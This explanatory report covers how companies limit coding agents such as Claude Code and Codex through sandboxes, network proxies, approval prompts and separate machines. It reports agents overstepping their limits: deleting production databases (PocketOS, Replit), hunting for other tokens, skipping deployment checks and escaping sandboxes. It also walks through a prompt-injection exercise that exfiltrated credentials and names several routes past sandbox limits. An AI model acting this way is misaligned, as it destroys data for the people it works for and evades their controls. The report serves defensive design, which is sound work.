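# Sandboxing and safe skill design for coding agents inside companies

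## What coding agents can do and why companies limit them

A coding agent is a language model that carries out software tasks by reading and editing files, running commands and calling tools in a loop. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two of the best known. Companies use these agents to fix bugs, write features and run builds, and some now let them operate the live systems that customers depend on.

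The model itself only produces text. A second program, the harness, passes information to the model, carries out the tool calls it writes and applies permission rules. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists tools, memory, sandboxes, permission boundaries and feedback channels among the harness's parts, and argues that how far an agent can work alone depends on the harness as well as on the model's reasoning. Most of the limits a company can place on an agent are in the harness or the machine it runs on.

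### One failing test

In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a developer opens a terminal in a project folder, starts an agent and asks it to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`, a file of login code. The harness sends the request to the model, together with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call to run `npm test`, the project's test command. The harness runs the command on the developer's machine and returns the output, which shows three failures. Next, the model requests the login code and its tests, and the harness supplies both files. On the third turn, the model requests an edit to `auth.ts` and another test run, and all three tests pass. The model then reports the fix to the developer in one line of plain text, and the loop ends because this reply contains no tool call.

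The model only wrote requests. The harness executed them and could have refused any of them. This job took four turns, but larger ones chain dozens of tool calls, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) mentions that an agent could make hundreds before it hands control back. Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, also points out that an agent's output includes whatever its tool calls changed on the machine, as well as its closing message. The visible change here is one edited file, but `npm test` runs whatever script the project defines under that name, so it may also have executed code that the developer had never read.

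### The developer's access becomes the agent's

Operating systems grant most permissions according to which user started a program, so an agent that a developer launches from a terminal starts with that developer's permissions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes this as "any command you could run", including build tools, package managers, system utilities and scripts. Claude Code's harness has rules that keep the agent to the project folder unless the user permits more, but the developer's account can usually read many files outside that folder.

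On a developer's laptop, cloud providers' command-line tools often store login keys in the home folder, and configuration files often contain tokens, which are strings of characters that let whoever presents them use a service. The service generally cannot distinguish a token sent by an agent from one sent by a person or a scheduled script. The laptop may also be connected to the company's internal network, and an agent running on it gets that connection too.

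Some companies have widened this access on purpose. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access had since become routine, and Anthropic says it has made its developers more productive.

Companies have three common ways to limit coding agents. One is a sandbox, a boundary enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine that limits what a process can read, write or connect to. If an agent inside the sandbox requests a forbidden file or website, the request fails regardless of the model's reasoning.

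An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse one proposed action. Its protection depends on how carefully the person reads it, and attention tends to fade after many prompts.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an agent loads when a task requires it. A company might use one to explain how to check a change to a web page, as in an example from Anthropic's *Getting started with loops*. The instructions guide the model but can't force it to follow them.

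So the computer enforces a sandbox, while an approval prompt depends on a person's judgement and a skill's instructions depend on the model's.

### Four sources of dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous and describes cases from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour.

The first is the overeager action, in which the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one logged case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent hit a login error during a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens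 that might work. When a deployment failed its preliminary check, a third agent tried again with the option that skips the check. Anthropic finds such behaviour hard to catch because it contains no hostile reasoning and each step looks like ordinary problem-solving.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy. Anthropic does not explicitly attribute any logged case to this cause, but one fits it well. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a cluster of shared computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to a colleague. Honest mistakes can be hard to distinguish from overeagerness, and Anthropic attributes a deletion of remote branches to overeagerness even though it began with a misread instruction. The difference still matters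 when writing rules for an agent, because an instruction to ask before touching production data, the live data that a business runs on, helps only if the agent recognises that data.

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content an agent reads to divert it from the user's task to an attacker's. Anthropic hasn't applied this label to any of the log cases it has described. The closest case is a controlled exercise from February 2026, described in its containment article. An Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt with a friendly request to run it. Alongside routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to read the file of Amazon cloud credentials in the employee's home folder, encode it and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic classes this as direct prompt injection because the instructions came through the user rather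 than through a web page or file the agent came across. The attack needed only the agent's inherited access to a readable credentials file and an open network connection.

The last source is a misaligned model, which Anthropic describes as typically pursuing a goal of its own. The log contains no example, and when Anthropic introduced auto mode it wrote that it did not see this in practice. But in September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models read the evidence in ways that favoured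 carrying on and pursued the task recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment.

That verdict blurs the four categories somewhat, since reckless pursuit of an assigned task looks a lot like overeagerness with worse consequences. The setting was also unusual, because the exercises called for hacking and the models ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. For a company choosing limits, the classification may not matter much, since a network block can stop credentials from leaving whether the cause is overeagerness, error, an attacker or the model's own aims. The cause matters much more for rules and training, which work through the model's judgement.

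### What has gone wrong at companies

The best-documented case involves PocketOS, a small firm that makes booking software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the event to April 24, 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day. According to his account, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It needed a token to do that and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also had authority over everything else in the account. One request to Railway deleted the production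 database and its attached backups in nine seconds.

The agent broke the written safety rules PocketOS had given it. When Crane asked why, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This "confession" got most of the press attention, but it is probably the weakest evidence in the case, because a model composes such an explanation after the event. Anthropic has conceded, about its own cybersecurity incidents, that it should not have drawn strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own account of them.

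*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for the host, Railway, agrees on the main facts. It says that the agent used a long-lived token with account-wide scope, and that Railway's programming interface ran deletions at once, while its website allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. The two sides differ over whether PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed but that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Either way, the deletion required several kinds of access: the agent could read an unrelated file, the file held a working token, the token could delete production storage, and the network let the request out. Without any one of these, that request would have failed.

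In *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, Farrant (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours and says Crane confirmed the following Monday that the lost data was back.

Accounts differ on what caused a December 2025 interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing unnamed employees, that Amazon's coding agent Kiro was responsible. TechTarget cites one source's claim that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon rejected this account and blamed a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions). A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

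It is hard for outsiders to determine who or what was to blame, but the access involved is less in doubt. An engineer's role had broader access to production than it should have, and the newspaper reports that an agent used that access. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, also citing the newspaper's sources, adds that the AI tools had the same permissions as staff, but their output skipped the approval that a person's work would normally need. Amazon later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

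In an older case that drew wide notice in July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit had deleted a live database during a trial by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin said the project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time. The freeze evidently did not remove the agent's ability to write to the live database.

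Such reports have continued with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian security site SecurityLab, describes how Claude Opus 5 wiped a production database in July 2026 after taking it for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. This was close to a textbook honest mistake. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes another apparent mistake, involving links that make one folder appear inside another.

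### The argument for limits

The case for limiting agents has four premises:

1. The agent has broad access.
2. It sometimes acts beyond its authority.
3. Some of the harm it can do is irreversible.
4. Reviewing the finished code does not reveal every action the agent took.

If all four hold, a company cannot rely on checking the agent's work afterwards and has to restrict in advance what the agent can do.

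Premise 1 is true of an agent that runs freely under a developer's account, but not of one in a tightly restricted container. The OpenAI paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes Codex's default mode, which can read files, edit within a set folder and run local commands, but has no network access. The premise describes an agent before anyone has limited it, which is what an argument for limits needs. It also describes agents whose users have removed the limits. The paper reports that frustrated users switch to Full Access mode, where the model's training to obey policy still applies but the local environment enforces no rules.

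The incidents establish the "sometimes" in premise 2, but how often is harder to say. Anthropic assembled a test set of only 52 real overeager actions from its employees' sessions. It says the set is small because each example requires a real dangerous attempt that someone then captures and labels. Serious overreach is probably rare per action, but agents take many actions. If one tool call in 100,000 went badly wrong, a company whose agents made 20,000 calls a day would have a bad one every five days on average.

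Better models seem to make fewer plain errors, but Anthropic cautions that they are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions nobody thought to write down. It has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. Anthropic says failures have become less likely, while the damage one failure could do keeps growing.

Whether premise 3 holds depends largely on what the agent changes. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can rewind, but Anthropic states that this does not cover databases, outside services or deployments. Even so, PocketOS did get its data back, and Abdelwahab reports that Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, however the request is made. Irreversibility therefore depends partly on how a service is designed, and a company can weaken the premise by insisting on recoverable deletions and separate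 backups. These measures do not help with stolen data, because a company can cancel a leaked key but cannot recall a customer file that someone has copied. Recovering the data also did not undo the disruption at PocketOS, where, by Crane's account, renters arrived on Saturday morning at counters where the staff had no record of them.

Companies usually check a programmer's work through code review, in which a colleague reads the changed lines before they go live. For the `auth.ts` job, those lines would show one repaired file, even if the agent had also searched configuration files for tokens or, as one agent in Anthropic's log tried to do, posted a script to a public sharing site for help with debugging. A fair objection to premise 4 is that the harness keeps records. According to Anthropic, Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine, and a reviewer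 who read the whole file could find the token search. But the file for a long session may contain hundreds of entries, and by the time anyone reads them the agent has already acted. The records kept by the service the agent contacts help even less. When planted text has steered an agent into sending data out, Anthropic observes, the log "just shows a successful, authorized API call". Premise 4 therefore still holds for code review, and full transcripts mostly help a company understand damage after it has happened.

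### If employees can have this access, why not agents?

One objection to sandboxing agents is that employees have the same access and make the same mistakes, yet don't work in sandboxes. Amazon defended Kiro on these grounds, saying that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the outage and, as The Decoder reports, that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Anthropic's phishing exercise gives the objection some support, because Anthropic believes a human contractor given the same script would have leaked the same credentials.

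Abdelwahab answers that agents work faster than people, take more steps, and act on an interpretation of the task that can drift. In Abdelwahab's view, they also often don't understand what "production" means to a business, and after an error they tend to keep going where a person would stop and ask for help. This account matches the PocketOS case, but it comes from the company whose interface carried out the deletion, and it is an impression without measurements to support it. Answering the objection doesn't require showing that agents make more errors than people.

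Well-run companies also limit their employees, through roles, peer review and separate accounts for production. The principle of least privilege, that a program gets only the access its task needs, is much older than coding agents. A developer needs wide access for a year of varied work. An agent fixing one test needs only a project folder and a test command, but if it inherits the developer's access, it gets everything the developer's whole job requires. The objection does hold against a company that confines its agents but leaves its staff with permissions as loose as those of the role in Amazon's account.

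Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that the field should aim for agents that people can trust with the same permissions as employees, but that "we do not live in that future today". A footnote adds that this "far future" might arrive as soon as late 2026. It is now late 2026, and the evidence on trust is mixed at best. Anthropic admitted in September that its testing before release had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as it later found, though this involved Anthropic's models rather than OpenAI's, in an unusual setting. Even if agents become trustworthy enough to have an employee's permissions, they would still have limits, because employees do, and the company would have to decide which employee's permissions to give an agent for each task.

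## The operating-system sandbox: limits on files, network and privileges

The sandboxes that come with coding agents on a laptop mostly rely on the operating system to confine a process (a running program). The alternative, a virtual machine, starts more slowly and is separate from the developer's own files and tools.

A program can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which normally grants access based on the account the program runs under. An agent running under a developer's account therefore has all of that developer's access. A sandbox adds a second check that applies only to certain processes, so a command can run under the developer's account with only part of the developer's access. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes how OpenAI has the operating system launch each command with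 reduced permissions, which every process started by that command inherits.

### Instructions, permission rules and sandboxes

A company that wants to stop its agents from sending data to unfamiliar websites could write "do not contact outside sites" in their standing instructions. The model will probably comply, but if it doesn't, nothing on the machine will block the connection. PocketOS had written rules of this kind.

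The company could instead add a permission rule to the harness, such as one that refuses any command containing `curl`, a common program for web requests. Ordinary code enforces this rule, so it does not depend on the model following instructions. But the harness checks only the text of the command, so this rule would allow `npm test` even if the script behind it contacts a website. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper about a research sandbox for agents, points out that matching a program's name cannot stop hostile code, which can rename the program or carry its own version.

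With a sandbox, the kernel checks a network connection when a process attempts it, regardless of how the original command was worded. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German comparison of four coding agents, gives the example of a strict domain list stopping a web request in an installation script that nobody has read.

Some vendors use "sandbox" for both text filters and limits enforced by the operating system. Unsloth, which makes software for training and running models, offers "low" and "high" sandbox security. The low setting searches the text of tool calls for dangerous patterns, and only the high setting uses the operating system to enforce limits. A company buying a product with a "sandbox" therefore has to ask which kind it is getting.

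Codex has separate settings for sandboxing and approvals. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the sandbox mode determines what a command can technically do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. If an administrator combines a read-only sandbox with a policy of never asking, a command that needs more access fails. OpenAI argues that this gives users a clearer basis for trust, since they rely on enforced limits and not only on the agent's intentions.

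### Files

File limits are usually stricter for writing than for reading. The kernel lets a command change files only in the project folder and a temporary folder.

On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandboxing system. Codex runs each command under a Seatbelt profile, a list of rules that the harness generates to match the chosen sandbox mode.

Linux offers several sandboxing mechanisms, which products combine in different ways. Bubblewrap gives a process its own view of the file system, in which some folders are read-only and others can be missing. Landlock lets a program give up access to every path except those on a list, and the kernel then enforces that limit. Seccomp blocks system calls (requests from programs to the kernel) that are on a blocklist. *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) names all three as parts of Codex's protection on Linux. In November 2025,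 *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reported that Codex used Landlock and seccomp, while OpenAI's documentation now lists bubblewrap and seccomp as the default.

Windows had nothing equally convenient. Until OpenAI built a sandbox for it, Wiesen writes, Codex users on Windows had to either approve nearly every command, including reads, or let everything run unrestricted. Wiesen's team considered and rejected three existing Windows features. AppContainer suits applications whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent's needs are not. Windows Sandbox provides a disposable virtual desktop, but Codex has to work on the developer's real files, and home editions of Windows lack the feature. Integrity labels would have opened the project folder to every low-trust program on the machine as well as to Codex.

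The team then built its own version using Windows's permission system. It created an artificial identity that belongs to no real user and gave it permission to write in the project folder. Windows lets a sandboxed command change a file only if the account running the command has permission and at least one identity on a short list, which includes the artificial one, does too. This prevents the command from changing most of the developer's files, because the account has permission to change them but no identity on the list does.

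Codex also keeps a few folders inside the project read-only. One is `.git`, which stores the project's history and scripts that the version-control program Git can run automatically. Others are `.codex` and `.agents`, which hold settings and instructions for agents. If a command could edit these files, it could influence what later runs outside the sandbox. The restriction is somewhat inconvenient because even `git add`, which marks changes for saving in the history, has to write to `.git` and so fails inside the sandbox.

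### Network

The simplest network limit is to block all access, which is Codex's default for commands. But agents often need some access to download libraries or read documentation. The usual solution is a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs.

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* (December 2026) documents how Claude Code's sandbox limits network access. A sandboxed command has no direct route to the internet. It can connect only to a proxy on the same machine, which connects to the requested host if that host is on an allowlist of domains. The allowlist starts empty. How Claude Code handles a host that isn't listed depends on the session's permission mode, and it may ask the developer whether to allow the connection.

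The proxy is useful only because the direct route is closed, as the history of the Windows sandbox shows. Wiesen's first version had no administrator rights, so it could not use the Windows firewall. Instead, it changed the settings that networking tools read to send their traffic to a dead address. This stopped most everyday tools, but Wiesen calls it "only advisory" because a program could bypass the settings. Hostile code would do so on purpose, and many harmless programs would do so because they had their own networking code.

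OpenAI's later design runs commands under separate Windows accounts that Codex creates. Codex uses one of them for commands that should be offline, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. Setup requires administrator rights. OpenAI's documentation lists "elevated" and "unelevated" settings for the Windows sandbox. The unelevated one appears to be the earlier design, so a company with Windows laptops should check which one it is running. According to Cornelißen, GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, has a similar weakness on Windows because its network protection there depends on programs respecting their proxy settings.

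Codex has a proxy that can limit commands to listed domains, but turning on network access does not turn on the proxy. Without it, commands with network access can connect to anything. When the proxy is on, a rule that denies a domain overrides one that allows it. By default, the proxy also blocks addresses on the local machine and private networks, even if an allowed domain resolves to one. This matters on a company laptop connected to internal services. OpenAI describes its check of what a domain resolves to as best-effort, and recommends that companies worried about hostile name servers add controls elsewhere on the network.

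### Privileges and child processes

Limits on privileges address the damage a process can do without opening a forbidden file or website, for example by gaining administrator rights or interfering with other programs. In Wang and Zheng's sandbox, seccomp blocks risky system calls that Landlock has no rules for. Landlock keeps a confined process from sending signals to programs outside the sandbox. A signal can stop a program, so without this limit a command could shut down the developer's other programs.

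On Linux, an ordinary program must give up the ability to gain new privileges before it can install a seccomp filter or Landlock rules. Therefore, `sudo`, the usual command for acting as administrator, does not work inside such a sandbox.

The operating system applies all of these limits to every child process, and the child cannot remove them. This is necessary because a command such as `npm test` starts another program, which may start several more. If the limits covered only the first process, the others would run unrestricted. OpenAI notes that Git, package managers and test runners all inherit Codex's boundary when the agent starts them. A sandbox can therefore contain a script that neither the developer nor the model has read.

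### One package installation

Suppose a developer has turned on Claude Code's sandbox and left its other settings alone. The agent needs a date-formatting library and asks to run `npm install` with the library's name. The harness puts the command through its normal permission process and then starts npm inside the sandbox.

npm first has to contact the public registry that stores JavaScript packages. The list of allowed domains is empty, so the proxy does not recognise the registry. Say the session's permission mode leaves the choice to the developer, who allows it. npm downloads the package and writes it into the project folder, where writing is permitted.

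The package includes an install script, which npm runs automatically as a child process. The script reads a settings file in the project, which is harmless, and then reads the developer's Amazon credentials from the home folder. The sandbox allows both reads because, by default, it restricts where commands can write but lets them read most of the machine.

Next, the script tries to add a line to a file in the home folder that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. The kernel blocks the write and returns an error, without relying on a person or model to notice the attempt.

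Finally, the script tries to contact an unknown host. The operating system blocks direct connections, so the request has to go through the proxy, which doesn't have the host on its list. The session may then prompt the developer to approve the connection. If the developer refuses, the connection fails and the credentials stay on the laptop. If the developer approves it, perhaps assuming that the library needs the site, the script can send the credentials out.

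Codex would have interrupted the installation earlier. By default, its commands have no network access, so npm could not have reached the registry until someone approved the request.

When the sandbox blocks an installation, Claude can ask to run the failed command again outside the sandbox. If the developer agrees, the install script runs with the developer's full access. Anthropic provides a strict mode that turns this retry off.

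Wang and Zheng also point out that a fixed set of rules gives the install step and the tests that follow the same network access, though usually only the install step has a good reason to use it. Their sandbox can withdraw network access when the test program starts. Codex's cloud version similarly has a setup phase that can go online and an agent phase that is offline by default.

### What Claude Code and Codex do by default

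Both companies published material on their sandboxes late in 2026. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes the file and network limits that Codex enforces on macOS, Linux and Windows. Bolin writes that OpenAI regards training and alignment as the foundation of agent safety, and built the sandbox as a further layer because running commands on a user's computer is very common and risky. The table combines the two companies' documentation. Its Claude Code entries for reads, writes and network apply only when the sandbox is on.

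| Default | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until someone turns it on | On |
| Reads | Most of the machine, including the credential files in `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials` | Almost anywhere on the machine |
| Writes | Project folder, a temporary folder and folders the user has added, except protected paths | Project folder and temporary folders, except `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` |
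| Network | Only through a proxy, with an empty list of allowed domains | Off |
| Windows | No sandbox in native Windows; available in WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows | Own sandbox in native Windows; Linux sandbox in WSL2 |

The most important difference between Claude Code and Codex is whether the operating-system sandbox is on by default. Claude Code's default settings restrict commands only through permission rules and approval prompts. With Codex's defaults, the operating system limits file writes and network access from the first command. Codex can also start in a stricter read-only mode, which OpenAI recommends for folders without version control, where a bad edit is harder to undo.

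In October 2026 Cornelißen found the same division among competing agents. Copilot's sandbox was off by default, and Cursor's was on in its recommended mode. Cornelißen judged Codex's defaults the strictest of the four, but noted that a single option turns off both its sandbox and its approvals. Strict defaults do little to protect users who choose that option out of frustration.

The products are much more alike in what they let commands read, and both allow broad access by default. Development tools load libraries, compilers and settings from all over a machine, and a narrow list of readable folders would break many of them. On Windows, one user account normally can't read another's personal folder, so after moving commands to separate accounts, Wiesen's team at OpenAI gave those accounts permission to read the developer's folder. Administrators can narrow these defaults in both products,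 but they have to know that the defaults are broad.

### Can a compromised agent steal SSH keys?

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, published in 2025 to introduce Claude Code's sandbox, claims that a compromised agent inside the sandbox "can't steal your SSH keys", the files that let a developer log in to servers and code-hosting services. It also explains why file and network limits depend on each other.

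An agent manipulated by a prompt injection can read a sensitive file and send it out if the sandbox doesn't limit network access. If the sandbox doesn't limit file access, the agent can escape and gain network access, for instance by changing a file that an unrestricted program will later run, such as the terminal start-up file in the npm example. Setting only one of these limits may therefore give a company much less than half the protection of setting both.

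According to Anthropic's current documentation, sandboxed commands can by default read `~/.ssh`, the folder where SSH keys normally are. That does not refute the 2025 claim outright, since stealing a key means getting it off the machine as well as reading it. But it does mean that the claim rests almost entirely on the network limit. For a sandboxed shell command, the claim holds if:

1. no allowed domain can pass the key on to an attacker;
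2. nobody approves a connection to the attacker's host;
3. nobody approves running the command again outside the sandbox.

The first condition depends on how carefully someone wrote the allowlist. The other two depend on how a person responds to a prompt, unless the company has set the session to refuse automatically.

The claim is also about the whole agent, but the sandbox covers only its shell commands. If a command prints the contents of a key, the harness passes that output to the model. The model can then use tools that run outside the sandbox, including one that fetches web pages. Those tools are governed by permission rules and not by the sandbox's list of allowed domains, so "can't" is too strong a description of the default settings.

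The sandbox's default settings might not have stopped Claude from sending away an employee's Amazon credentials in Anthropic's phishing exercise. With the sandbox on, Claude's shell commands could still have read the credentials file. The attempt to send it would have reached the proxy, which probably would not have recognised the address. Whether the connection went through would then have depended on the permission mode, and an employee who had already run a stranger's prompt because of a friendly email might well have approved it.

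A company can make the 2025 claim much closer to true by blocking reads of credential folders. In Claude Code, a `denyRead` entry in the sandbox configuration blocks only reads by shell commands, so the agent's built-in file-reading tool needs its own permission rule. Sandboxed commands also inherit Claude Code's environment variables, which are named configuration values that often include tokens. Another setting removes secrets from these variables. Keeping credentials off the machine entirely is safer still.

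### What runs outside Claude Code's sandbox

Anthropic's documentation is frank about what the sandbox does not cover:

- The built-in tools for reading, editing and writing files, fetching web pages and searching the web follow permission rules instead.
- Local MCP servers, programs that offer an agent tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, run with the user's full access.
- Hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set points, also have full access, as do several small helper programs.
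- Mods, a kind of extension, run their own code inside Claude Code without a sandbox.
- Some shell commands are exempt: those on an exclusion list, those that a developer has let Claude retry outside and, in most sessions, those that the developer types directly.

Some of these gaps are more serious than others. Permission rules are a weak control on shell commands because it is hard to tell from a command's text what it will do. They work better for the file tools, because a request to read a particular file specifies the whole action and the harness can refuse it by path. A company with good permission rules may lose little security by leaving the file tools outside the sandbox.

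MCP servers are a bigger concern because each is a separate program that may come from an outside supplier and may hold a connection to a company database or ticketing system. Even a strict sandbox around the agent's shell commands does not limit what the server can do when the agent calls it. Whether the server is also sandboxed depends partly on the product. Cornelißen notes that Copilot places local MCP servers inside its sandbox by default. Bolin's article includes an example of running an MCP server inside Codex's sandbox, and Wang and Zheng suggest giving each tool call its own confined process with its own rules.

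In Codex, the sandbox covers both the built-in file operations and the commands the agent starts. But "network off" applies to commands, not to web search, so outside text can still reach the model. By default, search results come from an index that OpenAI maintains, not from live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

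### Data can leave through an allowed domain

An allowlist restricts which sites an agent can connect to, but it doesn't restrict what the agent sends to them. A company might allow a code-hosting site so that its agents can download libraries, but the same site also accepts uploads, including to accounts that the company doesn't own. A proxy that checks only the domain lets both through. Because the traffic is normally encrypted, the proxy cannot distinguish uploads from downloads unless someone has set it up to decrypt the connection. Wang and Zheng therefore call limits on addresses and ports necessary but not sufficient.

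The same problem applies to destructive actions. An agent that manages deployments probably needs to contact the company's cloud host. If PocketOS had run its agent in a sandbox with Railway's API on the allowlist, the sandbox would have let through the request that deleted the production database, because this kind of sandbox doesn't check what a request will do or whether its token grants too much authority.

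Sandlock, the research sandbox that Wang and Zheng built for Linux, is one attempt at finer control. It uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce rules known in advance, while a supervising process makes the decisions that depend on what a program is doing. Its network rules can specify the type of request and the path on a site as well as the host. An administrator could, for example, allow downloads from one part of a site and refuse uploads. For encrypted traffic, the rules can only specify destinations unless the programs in the sandbox trust a special certificate that lets Sandlock read their requests.

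Sandlock can also hold a command's file changes in a separate area, where the developer can inspect them before keeping or discarding them. Discarding the changes doesn't undo network requests the command has already sent.

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, including attempts to read a file outside the permitted folders and to connect to a host that was not on the list, and Sandlock behaved as its rules required in all ten. This is modest evidence, because the developers chose the checks themselves, ran them on one workstation and did not report an independent attempt to break out. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, which is encouraging for a tool that may run dozens of times a minute. Unsloth reports delays of 50 milliseconds per call with bubblewrap, 110 with Seatbelt and 164 with Microsoft's sandboxing software on Windows, but its measurements and Sandlock's come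 from different machines and are not directly comparable.

Even with finer network rules, an agent is in danger when it has private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside. Wang and Zheng take this problem from the programmer Simon Willison, who calls it the "lethal trifecta". Many ordinary tasks need all three, so confining the whole task in a single sandbox cannot remove the danger. Sandlock lets a developer split a task into stages with different limits, for example by giving the stage that reads untrusted text no network access. The kernel enforces the split, but the developer has to choose a sensible one, and text that an attacker has shaped can still pass from one stage to the next.

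These limits protect the machine only if the sandbox itself works. *Codex Sandbox Escapes Show Why Agent Guardrails Can't Live Inside the Agent* (Smith, 2026) reports two security flaws in Codex's sandbox, which OpenAI has since patched. An operating-system sandbox also shares its kernel with the rest of the machine, so a kernel flaw can undermine every rule the kernel enforces. Wang and Zheng state that Sandlock is not meant to withstand such flaws, and they recommend small virtual machines for running hostile code from several parties on shared hardware.

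## Separate machines and credentials the agent never sees

An operating-system sandbox restricts what an agent's commands can do, but they still run on the developer's machine. A company can instead run those commands, or the whole agent, in a separate environment that holds only what the task needs. A script in that environment can't read the Amazon credentials in the developer's home folder, because the folder isn't there.

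### Containers, virtual machines and cloud sessions

A container is a group of processes with its own view of the file system, the network and other running programs. It uses the host machine's kernel, so it starts quickly. The developer chooses which of the host's folders to mount, or make visible, inside it. A dev container is a container that a code editor manages, with the project folder mounted. Anthropic publishes an example dev container that teams can copy into their own repositories, with a firewall that blocks connections to any destination not on an allowlist.

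The main weakness of containers, as with an operating-system sandbox, is the shared kernel. The security company Pillar Security says containers "aren't security boundaries", while Anthropic rates their strength as "setup dependent". For example, OpenAI warns that if a developer turns off Codex's own sandbox inside a dev container, a malicious project can send out anything the container holds, including Codex's login credentials.

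A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, which runs on virtual hardware provided by a program called a hypervisor. An attacker who takes over that kernel is still inside the VM and needs a second flaw to get out. A microVM is a small, fast-starting VM with most of the virtual hardware removed. Docker Sandboxes gives each agent its own microVM. *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*, by Sekaran and Selajev, explains that each microVM also has a private Docker Engine, the program that starts containers. This is useful because many projects start containers for their tests, and an agent that controlled the host's engine could use it to reach the host's files.

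A disposable cloud session moves the work off the laptop. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes such sessions for Cowork, the company's agent for general office work. Anthropic creates a sandbox when a session starts and destroys it when the session ends. The sandbox can't connect to the customer's internal network, and its outgoing traffic must pass through a proxy that it can't reconfigure. Claude Code's cloud sessions also run in VMs that Anthropic manages.

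| Environment | Shared with the developer's machine | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Kernel and mounted folders | Someone has to maintain an image with the project's tools; small loss of speed |
| Virtual machine | Physical hardware and mounted folders | Slow start, more memory, no direct use of programs on the host |
| MicroVM | Physical hardware and mounted or synchronised folders | Faster start than a full VM, but still some delay and extra memory |
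| Cloud session | Nothing, unless the user connects a folder or uploads a project | No internal services by default; the provider's servers process the files |

These categories are starting to merge. According to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026), Docker now offers the same microVM on a laptop or on Docker's servers. A company can also host Claude Code's cloud sessions itself, but it must then handle isolation, network limits and Git credentials.

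The set-up work is hard to estimate. In *Steerability via constraints*, Winninger (2026) proposes a personal system with a VM and two proxies that starts from a 100-line script. He describes it as a work in progress and did not test that part. A University of Cambridge division is trying out Docker Sandboxes, which the university's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes as an experiment rather than an agreed standard.

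Running an agent in a VM hides its activity from the security software that many companies install on every laptop to detect suspicious behavior. Anthropic learned of this problem when corporate security teams asked why their tools couldn't inspect Cowork. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

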